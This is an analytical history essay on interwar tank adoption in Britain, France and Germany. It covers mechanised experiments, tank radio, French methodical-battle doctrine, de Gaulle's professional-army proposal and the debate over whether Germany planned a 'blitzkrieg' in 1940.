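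The army also had an empire to guard. At any one time nearly a third of it was in India, and it kept garrisons in Egypt, Palestine and elsewhere. Battalions at home sent recruits to partner battalions overseas and periodically changed places with them, so both had to be organised in much the same way. This made it hard to reorganise the units in Britain around the tank. In 1928 General George Milne, the head of the army, rejected a proposal for an armoured division because he would have had to disband units that the empire needed. The Tank Corps survived the early 1920s largely by taking over armoured cars, which were more useful than tanks for policing the empire.

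### The Experimental Mechanized Force

In 1924 George Lindsay, a tank officer, proposed combining tanks, armoured cars and other vehicles in one mechanical force. The War Secretary, Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, approved this in late 1925, and Milne took it up in 1926. Milne offered the command to J.F.C. Fuller, the army's best-known advocate of the tank, who refused because he would also have had to train ordinary infantry. The job went to Colonel R.J. Collins, an infantryman, and Hansard (1927) records that he was to take charge at Tidworth, on Salisbury Plain, on 1 May 1927.

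The War Office's announcement, printed in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Experiments* (1927), listed a tank battalion, an armoured car company, artillery, engineers, signallers and an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns, compared with two per battalion in 1914. *War of the Future*, a newspaper report on the training, counted 45 tanks and four more that carried radio telephones. *Radio to Free Europe* (Clark, 1998) explains that there were so few radios because the army thought only the battalion headquarters and the commanders of its three companies needed to talk to one another.

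On 14 September 1927 a small armoured force cut short an exercise by the 4th Infantry Division by driving round the infantry and attacking them from behind. Two days later Collins's force started forty miles from the 3rd Infantry Division, closed the distance quickly and struck its flank, supported by artillery and low-flying aircraft. Against marching infantry and horse-drawn guns, the force could choose where and when to fight. But the exercises did not show how it would do against another mechanised force or a line of well-placed anti-tank guns.

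The 1928 exercises were less encouraging. The force, by then called the Armoured Force, had older tanks and fewer vehicles, and it mostly repeated the previous year's flank attacks. When tanks worked with infantry, they used methods close to those of 1917. Commanders noticed that infantrymen became sluggish and demoralised once they moved out of range of their own anti-tank guns, so some never reached their objectives. The army still could not keep vehicles of different speeds together, on roads or across country.

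On 27 November 1928 Worthington-Evans told Parliament that the force had "fulfilled its purpose" and that the army would disperse its units and form two new mechanised groups, one in the Aldershot command and one in the Southern (Hansard, 1928). Clark thinks Milne's real purpose was to restore morale in the infantry and cavalry and placate their supporters. Megargee gives the official explanation more credit, because the army already had plans for a mixed force of light tanks and infantry in 1929 and a permanent tank brigade soon afterwards. The army did form a tank brigade in 1931, which supports Megargee, but for two years in between it went back to practising infantry support and lost time it could have spent on a mobile force of all arms.

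### Radio and the tank brigade

Shouting and sending runners are little use for directing fifty moving tanks, and signal flags work only in clear view. Without radio, tanks had to follow a plan fixed in advance or stop while their officers climbed out to talk.

The army bought its first standard sets between 1925 and 1928, just after the inventor Guglielmo Marconi had shown the advantages of much shorter radio waves. The set that went into its medium tanks used wavelengths of 190 to 260 metres. In 1930 Marconi's company completed a tank set that used seven to eight metres. The difference matters because radio sets that are close together interfere with each other unless they use separate frequencies, and a set's frequency depends on its wavelength:

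frequency in megahertz = 300 ÷ wavelength in metres

- at 190 to 260 metres, the frequencies run from about 1.15 to 1.58 megahertz, a band 0.43 wide
- at seven to eight metres, they run from 37.5 to 42.9 megahertz, a band 5.4 wide

The second band had room for about twelve times as many separate conversations. An efficient upright aerial is about a quarter of a wavelength tall, or roughly two metres for the newer set and about fifty or more for the older one. A tank could carry only a fraction of the height the older set needed, which wasted power and shortened its range.

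Both radio sets suffered from static. They carried speech as changes in the strength of the radio wave, and the receiver could not separate the voice from the waves given off by the tank's spark plugs and metal tracks. Brigadier Charles Broad, who commanded the tank brigade of 1931, worked around this by reducing all his orders to codes of one or two letters, which his crews could also send by flag or telegraph. In the final manoeuvres he directed the whole brigade from his own tank through complicated movements in thick fog.

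The tank brigade was still improving in 1934. Pathe Gazette's newsreel *Mechanised Manoeuvres* (1934) shows its light and medium tanks crossing Salisbury Plain in August. According to Clark, its officers were by then controlling their units mainly by voice. In September the army combined the brigade with motorised infantry and artillery in a force of 240 tanks and 760 other vehicles, which would have stretched for 28 miles on a single road with fifty yards between vehicles. "Enemy" aircraft found the force early in the exercise and kept attacking until it withdrew without reaching its objective. Many senior officers took this as proof that large armoured forces were impractical. Megargee objects that the test was unfair because the army had put the force together in haste. The exercise did show that a mechanised force needed air cover and fewer trucks in its tail, and the army could have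 worked on both.

The army let its lead in radio slip over the next three years. It introduced a short-wave tank set, the No. 7, in August 1935 but issued few of them. By the 1936 exercises the old sets were so scarce that some units went back to visual signals. The government had also sent most of the tank brigade's newer equipment to the Mediterranean during the crisis over Italy's invasion of Abyssinia, and trucks stood in for the missing light tanks. At Arras in May 1940, British tank crews still communicated mostly by visual signals.

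Shortage of money partly explains why Britain did not put a radio in every tank. The Treasury had refused to pay for this around 1930. But the army spent only about £75,000 on its first standard sets over four years, less than 0.2 per cent of one year's army budget. It could have afforded several hundred short-wave sets after 1935, when its budget was rising. Clark blames officers who did not appreciate what radio could do for armour, and for these years he is probably right. According to the War Office's own history of the war, many officers still distrusted wireless in 1939 because the enemy could listen in and find their headquarters.

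### Two kinds of tank

In 1935 the army settled on separate jobs for its armoured units. The Royal Tank Corps would support infantry attacks with slow, thickly armoured "infantry tanks". The cavalry would replace its horses with trucks, armoured cars and light or "cruiser" tanks, and would form a Mobile Division to scout, screen the army and attack flanks. No unit's main job was to break through the enemy's front and drive deep behind it, a role that Fuller had imagined and that could be glimpsed in the 1927 exercises.

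Britain designed separate tanks for separate roles. Infantry tanks needed thick armour more than speed, and the first model managed only eight miles an hour. The fast tanks had thin armour and small guns. Megargee thinks one good medium tank would have served better than either type. Britain had led in medium tanks in the 1920s with the Vickers Medium, but the Tank Corps still relied on it in 1937, fourteen years after it entered service.

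The army also had too few tanks of the useful types. In August 1939 it had 60 of the 1,646 infantry tanks it required. More than 1,000 of its 1,300 tanks were light models, fit for colonial fighting. *Interwar* puts the British total in September at 146 armoured vehicles, against 3,890 built by Germany. The British figure can't include all the army's tanks and probably leaves out the light ones, while the German figure almost certainly includes them, so the comparison overstates the gap.

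On 4 April 1939 the government joined the cavalry regiments and the Tank Corps in the Royal Armoured Corps. The War Secretary, Leslie Hore-Belisha, described the merger as "association rather than amalgamation", according to the Royal Armoured Corps' *The Creation of the RAC*. The regiments kept their identities. Converting the cavalry took longer, and Salmon (2013) follows the process into 1942 in a doctoral thesis that draws on the memories of men who made the change.

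### How much was the cavalry to blame?

In *The Great Doctrine Disaster* (2023), the historian Alaric Searle argues that British teaching on tanks was coherent and innovative until 1935. He blames the decline on the army's decisions to suppress a new manual, *Tank Training*, and to mechanise the cavalry instead of enlarging the Tank Corps, which already knew how to use tanks. The army also stopped coordinating each branch's manuals with army-wide regulations and issued a stream of separate pamphlets.

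Searle's case against the cavalry is strongest on who got the tanks. According to Megargee, the General Staff knew that the horse was becoming obsolete but feared political chaos if it disbanded the cavalry regiments, because their officers were so prominent. Converting the regiments to tanks was the easiest solution, but it gave fast tanks to men who were still learning to drive them and who still saw their job as scouting and charging.

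In a second article, in Nuova Antologia Militare's *Storia Militare Contemporanea* (2023), Searle uses a 1926 committee to show how the army protected its cavalry. The chairman, General Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, sent a questionnaire to 52 officers, 33 of them from the cavalry. The committee counted 27 officers' opinions on the main cavalry force. Of these, 17 wanted to keep its strength, six would have replaced three regiments with armoured cars or machine guns, and four thought the force unnecessary. The final report kept the sword or the lance as an essential weapon and suggested lightening the horses' load by enlisting smaller men. Montgomery-Massingberd became head of the army in 1933 and led it when it made the decisions of 1935.

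The replies are weaker evidence of prejudice than they look, because officers answering the questionnaire had to assume that a continental war was extremely improbable and that the army would most likely fight in an undeveloped country. They also could not include tanks in a cavalry formation. Under those conditions, a sensible officer might well have kept the horses. Some cavalrymen were sentimental, and one general complained to the committee about the "veritable tank maniac". But Searle describes their attitude more as grief for a way of life that included polo and service in India than as hostility to machines.

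David French argued in a 2003 article, which Searle disputes, that the cavalry mechanised slowly because of a lack of money. That fits the years before 1936, but it does not explain why the army chose to convert cavalry regiments when it could have raised more tank battalions. Searle accounts for that choice more convincingly, though French is more convincing on the pace of change.

The army was also far from hostile to engines. It cut its horses and mules from 28,244 in 1913 to 6,544 in 1937. *Interwar* describes the force it sent to France in 1939 as rather more motorised than the German army. Trucks moved its infantry, and tractors were replacing the horses that pulled its guns. A reactionary officer corps would probably not have made these changes. But trucks, unlike tanks, carried soldiers to battle without fighting in it, so an army could buy them without much changing how it fought.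 Motorising everyone also left less money for tanks.

### The tank enthusiasts' mistakes

The reformers made serious mistakes of their own, although Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, the military journalist who took up his ideas, later did much to spread the story that cavalrymen had blocked them. Fuller compared tanks to warships that would set out from fortified bases to fight enemy tanks, with little need for infantry or artillery. Lindsay wanted an all-armoured force. Many officers in other branches who opposed him had no objection to mechanisation, but his plan would have made their branches nearly irrelevant.

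Many tank officers also believed that they could win without the other arms, and underrated the anti-tank gun. Britain's armoured divisions had many tanks but few infantry and guns, which hurt them badly in the desert. This weakness is the best evidence that the tank advocates did harm. If the army had done what Fuller wanted in 1927, it would probably have had more tanks in 1940 but the same difficulty combining them with infantry.

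Milne declared in 1927 that "it is the co-operation of all necessary arms that wins battles", and all four interwar editions of the army's main manual taught the same thing. But the army failed to put this doctrine into practice. Most tanks, heavy guns and machine-gun battalions belonged to higher headquarters, so a division commander had to borrow them. He could rarely rehearse with them, because the army fitted its brigade and divisional manoeuvres into five weeks a year. It held only two corps exercises between the wars, whereas Germany held them every year from 1926.

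Megargee goes further and argues that the army had no coherent doctrine, since each regiment trained as its colonel pleased. This is compatible with the existence of manuals, because they set out general principles that regiments were free to ignore. A good tank manual in 1935 might have brought training closer to those principles by teaching crews how to apply them, but only if the army had then given crews time to practise.

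### Before and after 1933

In February 1934, a year after Hitler came to power, the government's defence advisers named Germany as Britain's "ultimate" potential enemy. They recommended a continental force of five mechanised divisions, backed by fourteen divisions of part-time soldiers. Neville Chamberlain, then Chancellor, accepted that Britain had to keep Germany out of the Low Countries but did not expect Germany to be ready for war within five years. At his urging, the government halved the army's share of the programme and doubled the air force's. Army spending still rose, so the cut must have been to the proposed increase.

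Ministers had adopted "limited liability", the idea that France would hold the front while Britain blockaded and bombed Germany. Liddell Hart was its best-known supporter, although it removed the need for the armoured force he had campaigned for. In late 1937 Hore-Belisha, with Liddell Hart advising him, cancelled the army's plans for an expeditionary force and put air defence first. The Cabinet reversed this on 22 February 1939 by approving four infantry and two armoured divisions for the continent.

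| Date | Delay | Main cause | Was a dangerous enemy in view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–32 | Few purchases under the Ten Year Rule | Money | No, until Japan's attack in 1931 |
| 1928 | Dispersal of the experimental force | Morale of other branches, and a change of experiment | No |
| About 1930 | No radio in every tank | Treasury refusal | No |
| 1934 | Smaller programme for the army | Priority for the air force | Yes |
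| 1935 | Suppressed manual; separate roles for cavalry and Tank Corps | Rivalry between branches | Yes |
| 1935–37 | Few short-wave radios | Low priority within the army | Yes |
| 1937–39 | No expeditionary force | Limited liability | Yes |

The delays before 1933 did some lasting damage to British industry but left Britain level with or ahead of every other country, so they provide little evidence about the effect of rivalry. The delays after 1933 count against the strong form of the claim that rivalry overcomes military resistance to new technology. Tanks were usable by 1918, and Broad had shown by 1931 that one officer could direct a brigade of them by radio. Yet five years passed between the advisers' warning about Germany and the decision to send armoured divisions to the continent. By 1939 Britain had many light tanks but few heavier ones, and it had not integrated either with the other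 arms.

German rearmament did force Britain to act quickly in the air. Air force spending rose more than seventeenfold between 1933/4 and 1939/40, because ministers thought the existential threat would come from bombers. German tanks seemed unable to conquer London while France stood in the way. If the government had expected France to fall, it would have had a much stronger reason to pay for tanks. The effect of the German threat therefore depended on how the government expected Germany to attack, which is why the army came last.

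Once ministers changed their minds, army spending doubled in a year, and the limits became factory capacity and training. None of the officers who commanded the army's major formations in 1939–40 had ever commanded one in peacetime manoeuvres.

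## Why did France spread its tanks along the front?

British ministers could put their army last because they expected France to hold the front. France shared a border with Germany, had lost about 1.4 million men in the last war, and never doubted who its next enemy would be. In May 1940 each side had a little over 2,400 tanks in the west, according to *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (1974) by Robert Doughty, then an American army captain. Germany gathered its tanks into ten armoured divisions. France spread its six comparable divisions among several armies and kept about half its tanks in separate battalions to support infantry.

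### How a methodical battle worked

French officers took their doctrine from the War Ministry's provisional instruction of 6 October 1921 on handling large units, a document some called the "Gospel of the Army". They learned from it to fight a *methodical battle*, a series of tightly controlled, step-by-step advances under massed artillery.

Before an attack, staffs spent a long time building up an overwhelming advantage, commonly reckoned at three times the defender's infantry, six times his artillery and fifteen times his ammunition. Headquarters drew lines across the map and fixed a time for the troops to reach each one. It attached tanks to infantry battalions, where they had to keep to the infantry's pace.

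The infantry and tanks advanced behind a barrage to the first objective, usually one or two kilometres away, and stopped while the gunners adjusted their fire. After four or five kilometres the attack halted so that the guns could move up. If field guns stood two and a half kilometres behind the starting line and could support infantry effectively out to about seven kilometres, their cover ran out roughly four and a half kilometres into the enemy's position. Moving the guns took hours, because the crews had to haul up shells, lay telephone wire and find their targets again.

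The defender could use those hours to bring up reserves, as the Germans had done in 1915. The French accepted this because they expected to win by repeating the attack until the enemy had no reserves left, much as the Allies had done in the autumn of 1918.

Senior commanders made nearly all the decisions. According to Passmore's *Au contact* (2026), a study of French infantry tactics, the infantry regulations divided each platoon into three combat groups, each with a light machine gun, but forbade the groups to improvise. In 1925 the army consulted eight corps commanders, and five of them thought reserve sergeants unfit to lead even these small groups. Planners of the Maginot Line, the fortifications on the German border, preferred large forts to scattered blockhouses partly because officers in a fort could watch their men.

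In defence, the army was to hold a continuous front. If the enemy broke in, reserves would seal off the breach before anyone counter-attacked. This could work against an enemy who moved at the speed of marching infantry, but it required headquarters to learn of a breach and move troops to it before the attackers advanced further.

### The lessons of 1918 and the one-year conscript

General Philippe Pétain, who commanded the French armies from May 1917, had good evidence for his methods. In the spring of 1918, elite German assault regiments broke into Allied positions but then exhausted themselves against defences in depth, while ordinary French units fought well under firm control. Passmore adds that Pétain admired the management theories of Henri Fayol and Frederick Taylor, who wanted workers to carry out limited tasks on instructions from above.

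The role of tanks in this system was to help the infantry advance. The army's first tank attack, at Berry-au-Bac in April 1917, had failed, and after the war it put its tanks under the infantry. The title of the Ministère de la Guerre's March 1920 instruction describes tanks as "engins d'infanterie", or infantry weapons.

Short conscription terms strengthened the case for central control. Parliament cut military service from three years to two in 1921, to 18 months in 1923 and to one year in 1928. After serving, men stayed in the reserve until they were 48. By law the peacetime army existed to train recruits rather than to fight, and in a war most of its soldiers would be reservists who had last drilled years before. Officers thought such men could follow a timetable but could not cope with a fast-changing battle.

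The army also planned for a long war. Germany had more people and more industry, so France hoped to survive the first attack behind its fortifications, mobilise, wait for British help and attack later with superior forces. This plan left France without a force suited to a smaller crisis. When Germany sent three battalions across the Rhine in March 1936, the high command could offer the government only a partial mobilisation of a million men, according to Theatrum Belli's *La problématique des chars en France 1920–1939*, by the retired French colonel Claude Franc.

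### Where the tanks were in May 1940

| Formation | Number on 10 May 1940 | Formed | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tank battalions | 27 | 1918 onwards, with most of their modern tanks arriving after 1935 | Supporting infantry |
| Light mechanised divisions | 3 | 1935, 1937 and early 1940 | Scouting, screening the army and fighting mobile enemy forces |
| Armoured divisions | 3, with a fourth forming | Two in January 1940, one in March, one in May | Heavy attacks and counter-attacks |

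Each battalion of modern light tanks had 45 tanks, so the 27 battalions would have had about 1,200. Doughty dates the first armoured division to October 1939, but Franc says all four were formed between January and May 1940, which matches the usual dates. Either way, the crews had only months to learn to fight as a division.

French officers had been proposing such divisions for almost twenty years. General Jean-Baptiste Estienne, who had created the French tank force, called for a primitive version in 1922. In a lecture, he imagined 100,000 men with 4,000 tracked vehicles and 8,000 trucks or tractors covering eighty kilometres in one night. He also began work on the heavy tank that became the B1. An experimental B1 existed by 1923, but series production did not begin until 1937.

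Aimé Doumenc, who had served under Estienne, proposed large armoured units in 1927 and ran a staff exercise with an imaginary armoured division in 1930. Franc writes that members of the Superior War Council, the army's senior advisory body, then let Doumenc know that a post he wanted depended on his dropping these ideas, and that he dropped them. Franc cites no document for this, but if he is right, it is clear evidence that senior officers suppressed an idea they disliked.

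Bad luck and poor trials also delayed the creation of armoured divisions. In September 1932 the army tested a heavy armoured force with only three B1 tanks, adding lighter machines that could not work well beside them. Weapons and Warfare records that the army judged the exercise a failure and turned to light infantry tanks. In 1937 the council advised another trial. The army planned it for late September 1938, after the harvest, but postponed it when the Munich crisis with Germany forced a partial mobilisation. The troops could not use open farmland again until the next harvest, and by then France was at war. In December 1938 the council decided to form two armoured divisions, but neither was ready when the war began.

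The cavalry adopted tanks much faster. General Maxime Weygand, who became the army's designated wartime commander in 1931, had General Flavigny, the director of cavalry, organise a mechanised division. Its 1939 regulation was the French army's most forward-looking on armour between the wars, according to a history reprinted by Weapons and Warfare. The cavalry's traditional work of scouting, covering and pursuing required speed and quick decisions by officers on the spot, so its officers could adopt tanks without changing how they saw themselves. By contrast, Searle blames the conversion of the cavalry for much of the British army's decline in armour. Since the French cavalry adopted tanks readily, hostility to engines cannot explain why French infantry tanks remained tied to the infantry.

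### What the tanks lacked

French tanks often had thicker armour and better guns than German ones, but most had a one-man turret. The man in it had to search for targets, direct the driver, and load, aim and fire the gun. In the newest German medium tanks, three men shared the turret, so the commander could watch the battle. A small turret saved weight and needed fewer trained men, and the commander's workload mattered less when the tank only had to advance a kilometre or two to a line that someone else had chosen.

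Many tanks also lacked radios. The army spent 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment, according to an article in Small Wars Journal, and relied on field telephones and couriers. Officers could use these to run an attack on a timetable, but not to redirect a tank division that met something unexpected. The B1 used fuel so quickly that it needed refilling after a few hours of cross-country driving, which hardly mattered if the attack would pause for the artillery anyway. The cavalry's Somua tank had a longer range, though it too had a one-man turret.

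These weaknesses made the doctrine harder to change, because by 1940 an order to concentrate the tanks would not have given them the turrets, radios and fuel supply that fast operations required.

### De Gaulle's professional army

In 1934 Lieutenant Colonel Charles de Gaulle published *Vers l'armée de métier* ("Toward the Professional Army"), which proposed an armoured corps of 100,000 volunteers serving six years each. The corps would have six divisions, each with about 500 tanks and its own infantry and artillery, and a light division for scouting. De Gaulle thought that modern machines needed experienced crews, and that France needed a force it could use at once, even beyond its borders, while the conscript army mobilised.

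Paul Reynaud, a conservative deputy, took up the plan in parliament. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, later said that large armoured units had tempted him but that he had firmly opposed a professional army. French republicans remembered that Louis-Napoleon had used the army to seize power in 1851, and many saw the citizen-soldier as a safeguard against another coup. The book also came at a bad time, because in March 1935 the government was asking parliament to restore two-year service. The low birth rate during the First World War had reduced the number of recruits. Blum cited de Gaulle as evidence that the generals secretly wanted a professional army.

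Doughty found that every war minister between 1932 and May 1940 attacked the proposal for a professional armoured corps. General Joseph Maurin asked why France would advance beyond a fortified barrier it had spent billions on. Édouard Daladier saw the need for armoured divisions but feared that a professional corps would drag the country into an offensive adventure.

Among the generals, Weygand and Eugène Debeney, a former chief of staff, argued that an elite corps would take the best men and most of the money, leaving a second-rate army to defend France if the corps lost its first battle. This was a serious argument, because de Gaulle's force would have had little to fall back on, and the Germans themselves worried about the gap between their armoured divisions and the rest of their army. Weygand also complained that the plan contained nothing new. That was fair as far as the cavalry was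 concerned, but most of the other tanks were still models from 1918.

Doughty blamed de Gaulle for tying tanks to a professional army, which made both politically impossible. A more tactful proposal might have got further. General Émile Alléhaut, who favoured mechanisation, made the same criticism in 1935, asking what use a system was if domestic politics would not allow it. But Estienne and Doumenc had made no progress with their proposals before de Gaulle's book appeared, so his tactlessness can explain only part of the delay.

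### Doctrine, national choices or army culture

Doughty's 1974 article emphasised the republican tradition of the *nation in arms*, in which the whole people defends the country. His later book, *The Seeds of Disaster*, put more weight on doctrine. According to History of War's review, it argues that the army expected any future war to resemble the last stages of the previous one. This expectation best explains the army's treatment of tanks, because the army had settled its main principles by 1921, before one-year service and the Maginot Line. The 1937 edition of the 1936 instruction still called the doctrine of the victors of 1918 the authorised guide, and it compared the anti-tank gun's effect on tanks with the machine gun's effect on infantry.

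Eugenia Kiesling starts from the limits that French society imposed. According to the publisher's description of Kiesling's *Arming Against Hitler*, the French were neither blind to the German threat nor paralysed by it, and had good reason to trust their preparations. On this view, the army built the best doctrine it could for short-service conscripts and reservists, under governments that rarely lasted long enough to carry out a programme. Kiesling's account makes the generals' choices understandable, but money limited them less than one might expect. In 1936 General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the army, asked for nine billion francs, and Blum's government added five billion more.

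Elizabeth Kier, a political scientist, argues in a chapter of Katzenstein (1996), *The Culture of National Security*, that neither the German threat nor the politicians dictated a defensive doctrine. French war plans called for an early advance into Germany until 1929, and the army abandoned them when Germany was still almost disarmed. The left had cut military service to one year because it feared a professional army at home. The generals then concluded that they could not attack, because army culture taught them that only long-serving soldiers could. Other armies did not share this belief. Germany had put reservists in its front line in 1914, and French planners, who did not believe it would, underestimated the attacking force by at least 680,000 men.

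Kier's explanation fits the change in the war plans well. It is less convincing on tanks, because the methodical battle was already official doctrine when conscripts served for two years, and the return to two-year service in 1935 did not end it. The cavalry also built mobile divisions within a conscript army. The three explanations overlap more than their supporters suggest. Officers took the method from their experience of 1918, short service persuaded them that they had no alternative, and army culture kept them from checking whether this was true.

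The historian Douglas Porch rejects the premise that doctrine caused the defeat. In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, a review of Kier's later book, he argues that France and Britain failed to carry out their doctrines effectively. Some evidence supports him. On 14–15 May 1940, at Gembloux in Belgium, French infantry and artillery stopped two German armoured divisions that had attacked without waiting for their infantry. Intersec (2024) quotes the historian Jeffery Gunsburg, who called the battle a legitimate test of the French army's tactics. But the French were defending a position against a frontal attack, the kind of battle they had prepared for, so Gembloux provides little evidence of whether they could have dealt with an enemy already behind them.

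### A considered answer that became hard to question

In the 1920s methodical battle was a reasonable answer to a known threat. It used what had worked in 1918, suited the soldiers France had and was expected to save lives. The army also argued about it. Several generals wanted to use fortifications as bases for an offensive, and Passmore describes long disputes over how much freedom to give small units. When Weygand consulted senior officers in the early 1930s, many complained that the 1921 instruction was too rigid, and the 1936 version allowed somewhat more initiative.

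By the later 1930s, resistance is a fairer description. In 1935 the high command announced that it alone could define doctrine, and military writers then did little more than repeat the official view. German armoured divisions helped to destroy the Polish army in September 1939, yet the operations bureau concluded that French tactics needed no change. The army did learn something and went on forming armoured divisions, but it left its ideas about battle largely alone. *The German Armored Army*, a French General Staff study made after the armistice and published by the American War Department, acknowledged that in the German system the other arms adjusted their action to the tanks, while the French had treated tanks as support for infantry and artillery.

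Tanks could support infantry by 1918, when France was producing thousands of light Renaults, and could operate independently by the mid-1930s. French leaders recognised throughout this period that Germany was an existential threat, though it could not attack until after 1935. The army fielded modern tanks in large numbers between 1936 and 1940. By 1940 it had integrated them into slow infantry attacks, and the cavalry had partly integrated them with motorised infantry and artillery, but the armoured divisions had barely begun to do so.

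The French case is stronger evidence than the British one against the claim that rivalry forces rapid adoption, because France had a dangerous neighbour, money and tanks. Rivalry led France to buy the tanks in time, but officers could not learn from it which way of using them would win. Their only demonstration was in Poland, eight months before the Germans attacked France.

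## Did Germany win in 1940 because it had adopted the tank better?

In the popular account of 1940, the German army spent the years between the wars preparing *blitzkrieg*, or lightning war, in which massed tanks would break through with the help of dive-bombers and race into the enemy's rear. The French and British, in this account, kept to the methods of 1918. *Digests and Lessons of Recent Military Operations*, an official American study, gave an early version of the story when it credited Germany's quick victory over Poland in September 1939 partly to "new German concepts of warfare". If the account is right, the fall of France is the clearest example of a country losing to a rival because it was slow to adopt a new technology.

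### What each side had in May 1940

*Vergleich der Streitkräfte am Angriffstag (4. Mai 1940)* (2015), a chart of the opposing armies from the German civic education agency (bpb), takes its totals from the German official history, as does a second bpb chart for aircraft. The division types come from *Axis order of battle* and WW2 Weapons' *French armed forces 1940*.

| | Germany | Allies |
|---|---|---|
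| Divisions in the west | 141 | 144 (104 French, 22 Belgian, 10 British, 8 Dutch) |
| Artillery pieces | 7,378 | 13,974 |
| Tanks | 2,445 | 3,383, of which 3,063 French |
| Aircraft | 5,446, of which 4,020 ready for action | About 3,100, of which 850 in Britain |
| Armoured and light mechanised divisions | 10 | 6 French, with a seventh forming |
| Motorised infantry divisions | 8 | At least 7 French, besides the British force |

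Germany did not have more tanks than its enemies, even by Doughty's count of about 2,400 French tanks, which probably leaves out older machines and those away from the front. Germany led clearly only in aircraft, and the Allies widened that lead by holding back much of their air strength. About 130 of Germany's roughly 150 divisions were infantry that marched on foot and used horses to pull most of their guns and supplies.

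Most German tanks were also no better than French ones. bpb's *Panzerkampfwagen des Zweiten Weltkrieges im Vergleich* (2015) compares the Panzer II, a common German light tank, with the French Renault R 35. The Renault had 43 millimetres of frontal armour and a 37-millimetre gun, while the Panzer II had 14.5 millimetres and a 20-millimetre gun. The Panzer II was twice as fast, at 40 kilometres an hour. Germany had not fielded the tank on a larger scale than France, so any advantage in adoption must have come from integration.

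### Frieser's argument

Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German army officer and historian, attacked the popular account in Frieser (2005), *The Blitzkrieg legend*, first published in German in 1995. He argued that Germany had no plan for a series of lightning wars. German officers rarely used the word "blitzkrieg" and gave it no precise meaning. Most expected a long war against France and Britain like the last one, and were dismayed that Hitler had started it so early. The blitzkrieg theory came after the victory, to explain a success that had surprised the Germans too.

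The economic evidence supports the same conclusion. The historian Adam Tooze found no sign that rearmament followed a blitzkrieg strategy. The programmes of 1936 and 1938 aimed at a large, partly mechanised army, a bomber force and an ocean-going fleet. After the Polish campaign the army had only 541 of its newer medium tanks, the Panzer III and IV, and it needed an emergency production drive that autumn to build up the force that attacked France.

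The high command also disagreed about the campaign plan. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, first proposed an attack through the Low Countries, which would have run into the best French and British divisions. General Erich von Manstein wanted the main attack further south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. Hitler wanted to attack in the autumn of 1939, but bad weather forced repeated delays. In January 1940 the Belgians obtained parts of the existing plan, which encouraged the Germans to reconsider it. Halder at first opposed Manstein's idea but accepted it after war games in which intelligence officers, playing the Allies, reacted slowly.

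Frieser called the result a substitute for a strategy that the political leaders had failed to develop. According to HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, a review of the English edition, he thought that even a decent Allied performance should have stopped the attack. The plan put 45 German divisions, including seven of the ten armoured ones, against 18 weaker Belgian and French divisions in the Ardennes. Germany kept no armoured division in reserve, so it would have had none to meet a counter-offensive if the attack had failed.

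### From the Ardennes to the sea

On 10 May one German army group invaded the Netherlands and Belgium, and the Allies sent many of their best divisions north to meet it. Meanwhile General Ewald von Kleist led 1,222 tanks and more than 39,000 trucks and cars through the Ardennes on four roads. The columns were about 400 kilometres long, and they had to reach the river Meuse by the evening of 13 May, before the French could reinforce it. Petrol trucks drove among the tanks, and drivers took stimulants to stay awake for three days and nights. A heavy air attack on those roads could have ruined the plan, but on the morning of 13 May French intelligence still thought that the main German attack was in central Belgium.

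General Heinz Guderian's corps crossed the Meuse at Sedan that afternoon. The French had neglected this sector. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* describes how German generals worried about the fortifications in their aerial photographs until a Major Stiotta, formerly an Austrian army engineer, showed that they were only half built. Pierre Taittinger, a French deputy, had inspected the defences in March and written an alarmed report. General Charles Huntziger, who commanded there, saw no need for urgent measures.

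Tanks played a smaller part in the crossing at Sedan than legend suggests. German bombing badly shook the defenders but destroyed few bunkers. Doughty argued in his later study of the battle that the infantry crossed in rubber boats and took the bunkers at close quarters, with guns firing directly at the openings. Tanks followed in numbers after engineers had built a bridge. Infantry, engineers, guns and aircraft won the battle by working together, so it is better evidence of German training than of German tanks.

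On 14 May Guderian turned most of his corps west, although his bridgehead was small and his southern flank exposed. Weapons and Warfare calls this the decisive moment, because it pulled the rest of the army behind him. A prompt counter-attack might have turned the move into a disaster. The French 3rd Armoured Division was nearby but lacked the supplies to attack, and its commander lost his job for failing to move and supply it. The division had existed for less than two months, and its failure to attack is the best evidence that forming armoured divisions so late hurt France.

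Guderian's superiors repeatedly tried to slow him because they worried about how fast his corps was moving and how open it was to attack. When Kleist ordered him to stop and secure the bridgehead, the two men argued until Kleist gave him another 24 hours, in which he advanced about 80 kilometres. Further north, General Georg-Hans Reinhardt's corps was stuck in a traffic jam behind the Meuse until 15 May, when the French Ninth Army began to withdraw and the 6th Panzer Division broke through at Monthermé.

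On the night of 16 May General Erwin Rommel switched off his radios, so that nobody could recall him, and drove his 7th Panzer Division towards Avesnes through a French motorised division parked along the road. The next day Kleist again ordered Guderian to halt. Guderian offered to resign but was soon back in command, and he used permission for a "reconnaissance in force" to keep advancing. His leading troops reached the Channel coast on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

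The Allies still had chances that week. General René Prioux, the French cavalry commander, thought that up to 19 May a counter-offensive could have worked. But replacing Gamelin with Weygand delayed action by about two days, and refugees were blocking the roads. According to HistoryNet's review, Weygand's later headquarters had only one telephone, and its operator took a lunch break from noon until two.

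Frieser's critics reply that luck alone cannot explain the German victory. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* argues that a long chain of accidents would not all have favoured one side. The article's admiration for Hitler's judgement calls for caution, but the argument does not depend on it. Guderian and Rommel disobeyed orders in an army that trained its officers to act on their own judgement within a commander's general intention. The French also had opportunities, such as Kleist's jammed roads and Guderian's exposed flank, but did not act on them in time.

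### How the German army prepared

The strongest evidence for preparation comes from Murray's *Military Adaptation in War* (2009). After the First World War, General Hans von Seeckt, who led the small army that the peace treaty allowed Germany, set up 57 committees to study the war. Murray, citing the historian James Corum, says the committees asked which situations nobody had foreseen, how well pre-war ideas had worked, what the new weapons required, and which problems remained unsolved. The British army did not set up a comparable committee until 1932, and Montgomery-Massingberd then had its criticisms softened.

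German officers wrote the results into a manual in 1932–33 that stressed manoeuvre, quick exploitation of success and decisions by the officer on the spot. Robert Citino's *The German Way of War* (2005) traces the preference for short, mobile campaigns back through Prussian history. German officers could add tanks to this doctrine without discarding it, while French officers would have had to abandon the timetable.

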